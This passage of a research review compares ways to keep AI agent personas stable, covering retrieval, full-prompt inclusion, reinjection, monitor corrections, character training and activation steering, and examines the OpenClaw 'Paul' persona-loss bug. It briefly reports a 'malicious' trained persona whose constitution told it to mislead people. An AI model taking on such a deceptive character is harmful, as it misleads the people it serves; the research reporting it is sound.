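Platnick and colleagues also timed the simulations. They call this measure "time to convergence", but it is simply how long a simulation took to get through its seven steps. Agents that talk in circles take longer, because a conversation can go on until the Game Master, the agent that runs Concordia's world, ends it. The researchers therefore treat a short run as a sign of productive conversation. The average times in minutes were:

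| Model | Baseline | ID-RAG | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 103 (−19%) | about 75 (−41%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 524 | 218 (−58%) | 409 (−22%) |

The full graph was fastest with GPT-4o. The order was the same with Qwen, where the baseline took 120 minutes. The full graph was faster than ID-RAG partly because ID-RAG needs an extra model call to plan each search.

With GPT-4o mini, the full-graph simulations took nearly twice as long as the ID-RAG ones. This is the only result in the study where selecting facts clearly worked better than supplying them all. Platnick and colleagues suggest that a large, unfiltered identity context may overwhelm a weaker model. But Alice's whole persona is about 180 words long, which would take up roughly 0.2% of the 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) GPT-4o mini can read at once. The persona may still have distracted the model, but its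 length is unlikely to be the reason.

The difference in run time could also be due to chance. If three of the four full-graph runs had taken 218 minutes, the ID-RAG average, and the fourth had taken about 16 hours, the full-graph average would still have been about 409 minutes. Platnick and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of OpenAI's servers also affects the times.

Even a reliable time saving would be weak evidence that an agent stays faithful to its persona, because an agent that agrees with everyone, as Isabella tended to in Smallville, can also finish its conversations quickly.

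### Having the persona or lacking it

The baseline agents never had the written persona in their prompts, so their self-descriptions came from memory. The other two versions of Alice and Bob read all or part of the original facts. The quiz and the judge then compared all the agents with those facts.

Bob's persona begins by describing him as a progressive urban planner with 15 years of experience. The baseline summary that Platnick and colleagues print describes him as "analytical, technologically driven, and deeply committed to progress and innovation", but omits the number of years. The second quiz question is how long he has worked in his profession. Full-graph Bob can copy the answer from his prompt, while baseline Bob has to find it elsewhere in his working memory or make it up.

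A model almost certainly follows a persona better when it can read it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents with assigned identities. In an early version, agents scored 11.3% without identity text and 94.0% when the researchers supplied the text repeatedly. The identities were invented, so the models couldn't have guessed them. Any method that puts the text in the prompt would do well against a baseline without it, whether the software searches a graph, opens a file or pastes in a fixed paragraph.

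This makes the full-graph condition the most useful part of the election study. Someone who wants Alice to stay in character could skip the graph and the search and paste her 14 sentences into every prompt. In Riverbend, this improved Alice's alignment more than ID-RAG did, and runs with GPT-4o and Qwen were shorter. Platnick and colleagues included the condition as an upper bound, to show what ID-RAG could achieve if its search missed nothing, but pasting in the whole persona is also a simpler alternative to ID-RAG.

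Platnick and colleagues reply that small personas are a special case. They call the full graph an upper bound only for "relatively small Chronicles", and graphs learned from people's digital records wouldn't fit so easily into a prompt. The election can't support that argument, because Alice's graph has 17 nodes and Bob's has 16, small enough to fit in any of the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the graphs were small, explain that they lacked the time to collect real data, and call for tests with larger graphs.

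A test of the search would give every agent the same amount of persona text. Some agents could read five facts the search chose for the situation, others the same five facts at every step, and others five random facts. If agents stayed in character best with the searched facts, that would show the search helps. To test whether the graph matters, another group could retrieve sentences from the persona's plain text. The election experiment had none of these controls, so it can't show whether choosing facts to suit the situation helps.

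The test was also short for a study of long interactions. Its seven steps cover one working day, but Platnick and colleagues present ID-RAG as a method for long-lived agents. Longer tests wouldn't need new software, because the number of steps is a setting in the Flybits code, and the notes include a ten-step example.

### Philosophers under pressure

Masłowski and Chudziak used a stronger baseline, in which agents playing Kant, Aquinas, Mill and Bentham searched philosophical texts with ordinary RAG. They then added ID-RAG, opponent modelling (the module that stores the rival schools' weaknesses), or both. All versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model.

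Each debate is about the trolley problem and lasts ten turns. At turn 4, the software disrupts the debate with a new question. In one disruption, it asks whether pushing a person is morally different from pulling a lever. In the other, the five people on the track turn out to be convicted murderers, and the one person on the other track is a scientist who can cure cancer.

The main measure, doctrinal accuracy, is meant to be the share of turns in which an agent correctly applies its own philosophy. Masłowski and Chudziak also calculated the share of turns in which an agent refers to an opponent's philosophy.

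| Version | Doctrinal accuracy | Refers to opponent's philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| With ID-RAG | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| With opponent modelling | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| With both | 1.00 | 0.45 |

ID-RAG raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.90. The reported gain of "39%" is therefore 39 percentage points, or a relative increase of 76%. The gain was smaller for agents that already had opponent modelling, whose accuracy rose 21 points, from 0.79 to 1.00.

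Masłowski and Chudziak tested four versions under two disruptions and report n = 8, so each combination was tested in only one debate. Four philosophers share the ten turns in a debate, so each speaks two or three times. Mill's accuracy fell to 0.33 in the debate about pushing, which presumably means one turn out of three, so one different sentence could have doubled his score. Language models also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, and one debate per combination is not enough to tell how much of the difference in scores is due to this variation.

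A bigger problem is how the software decides that a turn is accurate. It looks for at least two keywords of the agent's philosophy. For Kant, these include "duty" and "categorical imperative". Consider two invented replies to the question of whether to pull the lever:

- "The categorical imperative makes it my duty to pull the lever, because five lives outweigh one."
- "I may not use one man as a mere tool for saving the others."

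The first reply reaches a utilitarian conclusion in Kant's vocabulary but counts as accurate. The second is much closer to Kant, but it contains neither of the two keywords, so it would fail unless the list included other words that the reply uses.

ID-RAG puts sentences about an agent's philosophy into the prompt, and these are likely to contain the keywords used for scoring. A model that repeats the prompt's wording will score higher, even if it reasons no better. Masłowski and Chudziak found that a single tutor with ordinary retrieval gave a Kantian defence of pulling the lever, which they say contradicts Kant's views. If that defence used two of Kant's keywords, their measure would count it as accurate.

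The keyword rule may also help explain why opponent modelling alone reached 0.79. Masłowski and Chudziak suggest that agents have to state their own position to attack someone else's. That would bring more of their own philosophy, and more of its keywords, into the debate.

Still, the scores probably reflect something real. Aquinas scored 1.00 with both modules, but sometimes 0 without ID-RAG's explicit limits. Masłowski and Chudziak report that without those limits he systematically abandoned natural law, the basis of his ethics, and that ordinary RAG gave him only general talk about morality. Never mentioning natural law is a serious departure from Aquinas's philosophy, and a keyword count can detect it. The debates are better evidence that ID-RAG keeps an agent using a philosophy's vocabulary than that it keeps the agent's conclusions faithful to that philosophy.

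### A contrast between teams

The largest contrast in Masłowski and Chudziak's results comes from another experiment, which didn't test retrieval. They compared mixed teams (Aristotle and Aquinas against Mill and Bentham) with teams from a single tradition (Aristotle and Plato against Aquinas and Augustine). Each line-up went through three debates, each with a different disruption. The additional disruption was the argument that tyrants have also claimed to act for the greater good.

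The measure was argumentative coherence:

coherence = coherent turns after the disruption / all turns after the disruption

A turn counts as coherent if it contains at least three keywords related to the original question or the disruption. The mixed teams scored 1.00 in every debate. The same-school teams scored 0, 0 and 0.17, for an average of 0.06. Six turns followed each disruption, so one of the same-school teams' 18 turns counted as coherent.

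Masłowski and Chudziak conclude that combining different philosophies with ID-RAG prevents debates from breaking down. But their system retrieves identities for every agent in both the mixed-school and same-school line-ups, so the two differ only in who is debating. The experiment could equally be evidence that identity retrieval doesn't keep a debate on its subject, since the same-school agents had it and still ended up arguing about faith and reason.

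A persona can wander off the subject and still stay in character, though. Augustine could do so while arguing with Plato about faith and reason. In the experiment that did vary retrieval, coherence was 1.00 in all four versions, including the one with neither module, so ID-RAG had no room to improve this score.

The researchers also had 22 students write arguments before and after reading material from one of the systems. The five who read a mixed-school debate improved by 2.2 points on a 6-point scale, compared with 0.4 or less in the other groups. This measures what the students learned, not whether the agents stayed in character.

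### No rerun on newer models

The closest thing to a larger test is a follow-up by the same researchers, *Decoupling Thought from Speech* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), which ran 270 debates on a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three agents with incompatible doctrines argue about what to do in a crisis, such as a blackout. One agent, for example, vetoes any plan that sacrifices some people for the sake of others. As they argue, the software introduces shocks, such as a loss of information or a forced trade-off.

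In the baseline, each agent retrieves facts about its identity and then speaks, without planning first. In the new system, a private planner retrieves the facts, imagines the strongest counter-argument and writes a strategy. The agent that speaks can't search its identity store, but it reads the strategy at the end of its prompt, where the researchers expect it to have the most influence. Over 90 debates for each system, an LLM judge rated argument quality at an average of 0.694 for the baseline and 0.822 for the new system. An intermediate version, whose planner worked without retrieved doctrine, showed no significant improvement over the baseline.

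All three versions retrieve identity facts at some stage, so the study doesn't show how the agents would behave without retrieval. It does give some reason to doubt that retrieval is enough to prevent drift. Masłowski and Chudziak list role drift among the failures of agents that react without planning, and their baseline is such an agent, even though it has ID-RAG. They also worry that retrieving too many documents, combined with rigid identity rules, can make an agent less coherent in a long debate.

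The improvement is hard to interpret. Compared with the intermediate version, the new system gives the planner access to the doctrine and takes the identity search away from the speaker, and either change could have helped. The judge's ratings correlated only loosely with human ratings (0.38 on a sample of 200 from standard collections of arguments). They also measure argument quality, and an agent can argue well while departing from its doctrine.

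Nobody appears to have repeated either of the original comparisons on a model released in 2026. The group behind ID-RAG has since worked on building Chronicles and sharing them safely. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that grounding text in an identity reduces persona drift. Khanzadeh and colleagues write that Chronicles already power agents in "deployed settings such as social simulation and extended reality". Neither paper includes a new test of whether retrieval keeps an agent in character.

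Zhao and Zhao tested newer models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in August 2026. But their software loaded each agent's identity from a file at the start of every session, so they did not test retrieval. They list retrieval as one of several ways to deliver an identity that future experiments could compare.

A rerun with newer models could go either way. They may make better use of what the search returns, or they may follow a short persona so well that searching it adds nothing. The election's run times give only a slight hint. The stronger of the two OpenAI models finished soonest with the whole persona in its prompt, and only the weaker one finished sooner with a selection.

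## The case for keeping the whole persona in the prompt

The simplest alternative to identity retrieval is to include the whole persona in the system prompt on every turn, so a search can't miss a relevant fact. In the election study, supplying the whole persona also improved Alice's conduct more than ID-RAG did.

Most personas are short enough to keep whole in the prompt. A detailed persona of 3,000 words is about 4,000 tokens, which would fill 0.4% of the million-token context window of Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026).

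Resending the same text is also cheap. A provider can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt starts with the same text. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million new tokens but $0.20 per million tokens read from this cache. Rereading a 4,000-token persona costs $0.0008, or 80 cents for a thousand turns. The same $0.0008 buys 100 tokens of new text. A search that picks different facts at each step keeps adding new text, so retrieving a few sentences can cost more than resending the whole persona, even before counting the extra model call that plans the search. The saving disappears if the agent sits idle until the cache expires.

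The system prompt is also the natural place for a persona because developers train models to prioritize its instructions over later messages. An accident in February 2026 showed what can happen when a persona disappears from the system prompt.

### How Paul stopped being Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran all day on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. Its software also sent it scheduled messages, called heartbeats, so that it could check whether anything needed doing. If nothing did, Paul replied with a fixed acknowledgement.

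In a case described in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), the user sent an ordinary greeting after a series of these heartbeats. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord, although the conversation was taking place there. When the user pointed this out, the agent went back to chatting as Paul, apparently as normal.

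Fraile Navarro first suspected that the heartbeats, dozens of identical automated exchanges, had pushed the persona aside, much as Platnick and colleagues think trivial memories crowd out an agent's identity. To test this, Fraile Navarro rebuilt the exchanges with the same model and replayed the original conversation word for word. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout, and the agent answered normally in all 46 tests.

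The cause turned out to be a software fault. Paul ran on a customised version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an OpenClaw agent's personality, values and communication style are stored in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Paul's OpenClaw called the model through Claude Code, which has a long system prompt of its own. OpenClaw added the persona to that prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one, and Claude Code didn't save the addition. From the second turn on, the model received the whole conversation but no persona.

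Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the software sent to the model in a two-turn session. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21 messages of conversation history were intact. The missing 17,176 characters contained the persona, the instructions for heartbeats and information about the chat channel. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 4,300 tokens, so even a working agent's persona and instructions would easily fit in every prompt.

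### Taking the persona away and putting it back

Fraile Navarro used the fault to remove the persona while leaving the conversation in place. In the main experiment, the agent went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then received the original greeting. The software supplied the persona on every turn in 20 sessions and only on the first turn in 40.

A reply could fail in three ways. The agent might send the user a heartbeat acknowledgement, fail to recognise that the user was talking to it over Discord, or treat Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro calls this last failure identity dissociation. None of the 20 agents that had the persona on every turn failed in any of these ways. Of the other 40, 37 did:

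| Heartbeats before the greeting | Any failure | Identity dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, so the persona was not lost gradually. More heartbeats changed the form of the failure. After one, half the agents answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement, but after 15 none did, and they explained in full sentences that the message was meant for Paul.

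Losing the persona did not always cause dissociation. In another 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation rich in references to the persona, then removed the persona from the system prompt, and none of the 20 agents dissociated. The conversation evidently gave the model enough information to stay in character for at least one more turn, whereas a heartbeat exchange contains almost nothing that only Paul would say. But the two kinds of exchange differed in both speaker and topic, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

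All ten agents answered as Paul when the software restored the persona for the greeting. In five other sessions, Fraile Navarro removed and restored the persona within one conversation. All five agents spoke of Paul in the third person while the persona was missing and in the first person on the next turn, when it was back.

Correcting the agent was much less reliable. The reply that had seemed to bring Paul back in February restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 sessions with a failure. More often, the agent mistook the correction for part of somebody else's conversation, as when one answered, "Not for me".

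The user might not have seen the evidence, because OpenClaw removed heartbeat acknowledgements from the start and end of replies and sent nothing if no text was left. Fraile Navarro calculates that OpenClaw would have dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies and removed the acknowledgement from another 19. In those 19 cases, the user would have received an odd remark about Paul without the clue that the agent was still answering a heartbeat.

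### Represented and enacted identity

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented identity, which the context contains information about, from an enacted one, which "I" refers to in the model's output. Paul was represented in all these conversations, because the history was about him. Whether the model enacted Paul depended on the system prompt and on what had just been said.

An agent can seem to have recovered its persona and still not identify as it. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had seemingly recovered after the correction, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul. Thirteen said they were Claude, and four said they were Claude and treated "Paul" as a label, such as the name of the bot. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which had the persona on every turn, answered as Paul. They also mentioned the underlying model, but as a technical detail, as in "Paul Opus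 4.5 under the hood".

Those counts come from a scoring rule that Fraile Navarro revised after seeing the replies. The original rule didn't say clearly how to score an answer that mentioned both Paul and the model, and three LLM judges applying it counted from 6 to 17 of the 17 comparison agents as Paul. Under the revised rule, the judges score which identity the speaker claims as its own, and all three agreed on every reply. The judge chosen in advance had already found a gap of 15 of 17 against 0 of 18 under the original rule, which makes the revision less suspect than such a change would normally be.

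The name "Paul" in the greeting also mattered. When Fraile Navarro left it out, none of ten agents without the persona dissociated, and their replies looked healthy. But when asked directly, all ten said they were Claude, so the name had only revealed a change that had already happened.

Fraile Navarro's agents held an acceptable conversation while getting their own identity wrong. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues saw the reverse in their simulated students, who kept describing themselves correctly while their behaviour drifted. Answers to direct questions about identity can therefore mislead in both directions. They are also the only evidence in Fraile Navarro's study for much of what it calls enactment. Nobody measured whether the agents kept Paul's opinions, humour or habits, so some that called themselves Claude may still have behaved much like Paul.

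The experiments show that the persona should reach the model on every turn, but identity retrieval also supplies persona text at every step. No agent received only part of the persona, so the lopsided results don't show whether a designer needs to include all of it or whether a few well-chosen facts would have kept Paul from drifting.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the system prompt. Removing the persona from the system prompt took its text out of the context entirely, apart from whatever the conversation revealed about Paul. An ordinary message containing the same text might have worked just as well. The remaining system prompt was Claude Code's, 27,478 characters written for a different assistant, which may have made it easier for the model to fall back on being Claude.

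The evidence also comes from one persona on one model, released in 2025, and one software setup. Fraile Navarro sent the heartbeats in quick succession, so the sessions provide little evidence about an agent that runs for months.

### One setting in OpenClaw

Paul's fault came from a single setting. OpenClaw's manual gives three options for when the software sends a system prompt to a tool such as Claude Code: "first", "always" or "never". An early 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *cli backends* lists "first" as the default for Claude Code. This would be harmless if Claude Code kept the prompt, but it needs some of its settings passed again each time a session is resumed. Anthropic's manual has a section headed "Flags to pass again when you resume".

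Three months after Paul's lapse, someone else reported that resumed OpenClaw sessions were behaving like generic Claude. According to Fraile Navarro, the developers then made OpenClaw resend the persona on every turn by default and kept the old behaviour as a legacy option. Users have reported similar faults in Claude Code itself and in pi, another program for running agents.

By July 2026, OpenClaw's *CLI backends* no longer listed "first" among the defaults for Claude Code, but the sample configuration for connecting other tools still used it. A developer who copied the sample for a tool that doesn't retain its system prompt would recreate the problem Paul had.

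Software meant to include the whole persona in every prompt can still leave all of it out by mistake, but this error is easier to catch than a search that returns the wrong facts. A developer can write an automatic test that looks for the same fixed text in every request, whereas checking a search requires judging which facts were right for each situation.

Including the persona in every prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenClaw's *system prompt* says the same of the safety rules given to its agents, which "guide model behavior but do not enforce policy". For strict limits, it tells operators to restrict which tools an agent can use and to require approval for its actions. In the fire control station, for example, only a lock on the gas release can guarantee that the agent doesn't release the gas too soon.

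### Reminding a model of what it already has

Ruth drifted even though her persona, unlike Paul's, was still in the system prompt. By the fortieth exchange she was offering to chair the working group. In a case like hers, a designer can try reinjection, which puts the persona text closer to the reply the model is about to write.

An early test used goals rather than characters. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers who were shopping or changing a flight. At turns 4 and 7, the software restated what the customer wanted. To measure drift, the researchers compared the probabilities that the customer model gave to each possible next token, q, with those from GPT-4.1, p. They treated GPT-4.1 as an example of a customer who sticks to the goal. The divergence at turn t is

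D_t = Σ q_t(y) log(q_t(y) / p_t(y)), summed over all possible tokens y

The divergence, D, is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. Without reminders, it levelled off instead of growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues estimated where it would settle by fitting a straight line, ΔD = a + bD, to its change from one turn to the next and finding where that change is zero, at D = −a/b. For the smallest Llama model, the estimate was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. Across the three models, reminders also raised an LLM judge's ratings of how well the customer kept to its profile and goal by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

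These conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a customer's goal is easier to maintain than a character. An airline agent reminds the customer of the goal by asking which flight they want, but few people who talk to Ruth will remind her to be blunt. A high divergence may also only mean that a model phrases things differently from GPT-4.1.

### Students who lose their symptoms

Leins and colleagues ran a larger test with personas. One model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another played the friend. The persona describes a student who loses focus, misplaces things, puts off hard tasks and interrupts people. The student does these things often in the high-intensity version and only sometimes in the moderate version.

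The student models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model had 25 conversations for every combination of two intensities and six conditions, for a total of 1,200. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges. They read the latest four messages without seeing the persona and rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms from a standard ADHD questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. The researchers averaged the four judges' ratings, which agreed closely.

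In the control condition, the software added nothing, and the student simply had the persona in the system prompt. In the other five, it also inserted a message that the model saw for its next reply only. The message had one of three contents:

- **Full persona:** the complete text of the persona again, which is reinjection.
- **Short reminder:** two fixed sentences, beginning "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt."
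- **Targeted instruction:** two to four new sentences about the behaviour that had slipped.

A separate model, the monitor, wrote the targeted instructions. It read the whole persona, the latest four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at turn 4. If the student had become too attentive, for instance, the monitor might write: "Lose track of your friend's question and start talking about the worksheet you left on the bus." (This instruction is invented.)

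The full persona and the short reminder each came in two versions. On the fixed schedule, the software inserted them after turns 8, 16 and 24. In the adaptive version, it inserted them whenever the student's score was at least 4.3 points or so away from where it had been at turn 4. The targeted instructions were always adaptive. These were the average scores at the first and last measurements, with the reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8:

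| What the software inserted | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against relying on the system prompt. Those students had the whole persona in the system prompt on every turn, and their scores still fell by nearly three-quarters. The models were from 2026 and the conversations were short, so the persona was not buried under a huge context.

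Some of that fall may not be drift. The judges saw only four messages at a time, and a student who has already described losing a worksheet has no reason to describe it again at turn 20. The friend was told to listen attentively and ask thoughtful questions, which may have encouraged calm reflection. A real student with ADHD might also score lower towards the end of such a conversation, but the study has no human conversations for comparison. This doubt applies much less to the differences between conditions, because every student talked to the same kind of friend.

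The 87% figure also overstates the benefit of targeted instructions because it covers only the decline after turn 8, when the students had already lost several points. Over the whole conversation, students with targeted instructions lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 lost in the control condition. Reinjecting the full persona cut the total loss by about a third, and the short reminder by about a fifth.

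### How often to repeat it

On the fixed schedule, the full persona helped for only a few turns. The average score rose by 0.8 points between measurements when the software inserted the persona between them, and fell by 5.2 when it didn't. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the second figure includes the steep drop between turns 4 and 8, before any insertion. But a brief benefit fits the design, since each inserted message disappeared from the context after one reply.

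In a follow-up with another 200 conversations, Leins and colleagues tested more frequent reinjection by inserting the full persona five times instead of three. At turn 24, students on this schedule scored 4.6 points higher than those on the ordinary one, who had gone without an insertion since turn 16. At turn 28, when both groups had just had an insertion, the scores were almost the same, at 13.6 and 13.2. The frequent schedule still left most replies without a fresh copy of the persona, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the software repeated it before each reply.

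The inserted text also lacked the system prompt's authority. The software put it in the user's turn, labeled as coming from the system. A persona repeated in a real system message might have more effect.

The adaptive versions, which waited for signs of drift, did no better overall than the fixed schedule. They typically inserted the full persona four times and the short reminder five times, compared with three on the fixed schedule. An adaptive system can act only after the student has drifted far enough to trigger it, whereas a schedule may act earlier. A different threshold might give a different result, but even with this one the system had to measure drift constantly.

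Across both schedules, repeating the full persona slowed the decline more than a short reminder pointing back to it did, and the difference was statistically significant. With the moderate persona, the reminder had no clear effect. If the model had only needed a cue to look back at its instructions, the short reminder should have been enough. Having the description itself close to the reply apparently helps, which is some support for supplying the whole persona, provided the software doesn't supply it only at the top.

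### Naming what has slipped

The success of the targeted instructions complicates the case for both approaches. Two to four sentences worked much better than the whole persona, so more text is not always better. But the monitor wrote those sentences by reading the entire persona and comparing it with what the student had just been doing, not by searching a store for relevant facts.

Identity retrieval may well miss Ruth's bluntness because it selects the parts of the persona that match the situation. A monitor instead selects traits that are missing from the agent's behaviour. If Ruth had thanked the engineer three times in the last four messages, the monitor would detect this and instruct the model to be short with him.

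However, the 87% is open to a serious objection, because the monitor wrote its instructions from ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used for the final score. If the rating for fidgeting fell from 2 to 0, the monitor could ask for fidgeting, and the judges would look for it in the next few messages. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have improved the score without making the student more faithful to the persona in general. A student who lists symptoms on request might even be less convincing.

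The target was also the student's own score at turn 4, not an independent judgement of what the persona calls for. If a model exaggerated its symptoms at the start, the monitor would have helped it keep exaggerating. The targeted condition differed from reinjection in having a second model, a record of recent behaviour and advice suited to the current topic, and any of these could account for part of the gain. A fairer test would score the students on behaviour that the monitor had received no ratings for, preferably with human judges.

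A designer could combine the approaches by keeping the whole persona in the system prompt on every turn and having a monitor add short corrections. For a persona of ordinary length, this needs no graph or search, but it does need a way to measure behaviour. Psychologists had already written a questionnaire for ADHD, but none exists for a persona like Ruth, a dairy farmer who distrusts consultants. Someone would have to decide which of her habits to track, and the monitor could correct only those.

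## The case for putting the persona into the model itself

Retrieval and reinjection both deliver the persona as text, which competes with the rest of the context. Leins and colleagues' simulated students had their whole persona in every prompt and still lost most of their symptoms. The alternative is to train the model or adjust its internal activity as it writes, so that it stays in character whatever the conversation contains.

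An agent's own earlier replies also influence its behavior, and they can work against the retrieved persona. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave four open models simple rules, such as answering in bullet points, and padded the conversations to as many as 50 turns. The models obeyed far less often when the assistant's replies in the padding broke the rule than when they followed it. The study tested simple rules rather than personas, but the same thing could happen to Ruth. Each courteous reply to the engineer becomes an example for the next one, and retrieving her distrust of consultants doesn't remove those examples.

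### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Developers often train a chatbot by having it talk to a simulated customer or student that stays fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues instead kept the chatbot fixed and trained the simulated person, who was a patient talking to a therapist, a student talking to a teacher, or a partner in casual conversation. Without this training, models play these roles badly. A depressed patient may be cheerful after a few turns, and a student who is supposed to prefer lectures may go along with whatever the teacher tries.

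The method is reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, is given a persona and holds a conversation. An LLM judge gives each of its lines a prompt-to-line score of 1 or 0, which serves as the reward. In an invented example, a therapist suggests a morning walk to a depressed patient played by the model. The reply "I feel wonderful already" would earn 0, and "I didn't get out of bed until two" would earn 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then uses the rewards to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model receives the whole dialogue so far at each turn, so training also covers staying in character late in a conversation.

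Training raised consistency by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. PPO also did better than two other training methods, and consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Abdulhai and colleagues say training cut inconsistency by over 55%, but that figure seems to refer to the chat partner's gain in consistency. The actual cut may have been larger. If the untrained chat partner started at 0.62, its score in their earlier tests, a 58.5% increase would bring it to 0.98, and the share of lines that clashed with the persona would have fallen from 38% to 2%.

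The main weakness is that the same measure serves as both the reward and the main test. A model could learn to score well with the judge by mentioning its persona in every line. Human ratings of ten dialogues supported the improvement, and on the patient task the judge agreed with people 88% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other. But the test conversations used only ten personas, which may also have appeared in training. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalize a patient persona that improves for good reasons.

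This training teaches the model to follow whichever persona is in its prompt more closely, rather than building one character into the model. One training run per role covers many personas, including 100 different patients.

Other training can instead make models respond less to persona prompts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports this effect from reinforcement learning on answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The effect is useful when a badly chosen persona would make the model's answers worse, but it also makes the model worse at playing a role. The paper proposes a training method meant to preserve both the resistance to bad personas and the ability to play a role.

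### Training one character from a written description

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built single characters into models. They wrote a constitution for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."

Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model being trained answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training adjusts the model to favor the teacher's answers over its own. In the second, the new model writes 10,000 texts about itself, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then train it on all of this text. After that, it stays in character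 with no description of the persona in the prompt.

Maiya and colleagues trained all 11 personas into three small open models and compared them with personas in system prompts and with activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. In one test, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer as themselves, then used a classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas to identify which one had written each reply. The classifier was most accurate on average with the trained models. Models given a persona in the system prompt often went back to being the usual helpful assistant. But a prompted model arguably should stop role-playing when a user asks it to, so this test provides little evidence about drift that happens without such a request.

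In another test, closer to Ruth's problem, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply, so the conversation opened with ordinary assistant prose. The trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score on that second reply for models with only the first stage of training and for models with both stages. The last two columns show how often an LLM judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

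| Model | First stage only | Both stages | Beat prompting | Beat steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

These are good scores for a model whose context contains only an out-of-character example. However, one out-of-character reply puts much less pressure on a persona than forty exchanges with a persuasive engineer, and Maiya and colleagues did not run this test on a model with the persona in its prompt.

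They tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks and report little or no loss of general ability. The malicious Llama was an exception, falling from 67.4% to 53.9% on a test of general knowledge, perhaps because its constitution included instructions to mislead people. The loving version of Qwen also lost about 7 points on a test of truthfulness, but it gained 10 on a test of common-sense reasoning.

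All 11 personas are manners of speaking or broad values, and none includes biographical details such as a father who drained the lower field. Training of this kind might make a model reliably blunt, the trait a search of Ruth's persona is likely to miss, but the model would still need another source of information about the bypass.

### Limiting movement along the Assistant Axis

Researchers can also control a persona without training. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each of its layers. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. The models also answered as themselves. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and defined the Assistant Axis as a difference:

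v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation as the other characters

The further a model's activations lie along v, the more it resembles the default assistant. To see what moves a model along v, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, especially when users confided in them or pressed them to describe their inner experience.

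The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend largely on what the user has just written, although the earlier conversation shapes that message.

Coding may not keep a model's persona stable in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models as agents on long coding tasks and found that some drifted substantially from the default assistant. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

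To keep a model near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for its position on the axis. If h is the activation at one layer and ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along v, the software replaces h as follows:

h_new = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

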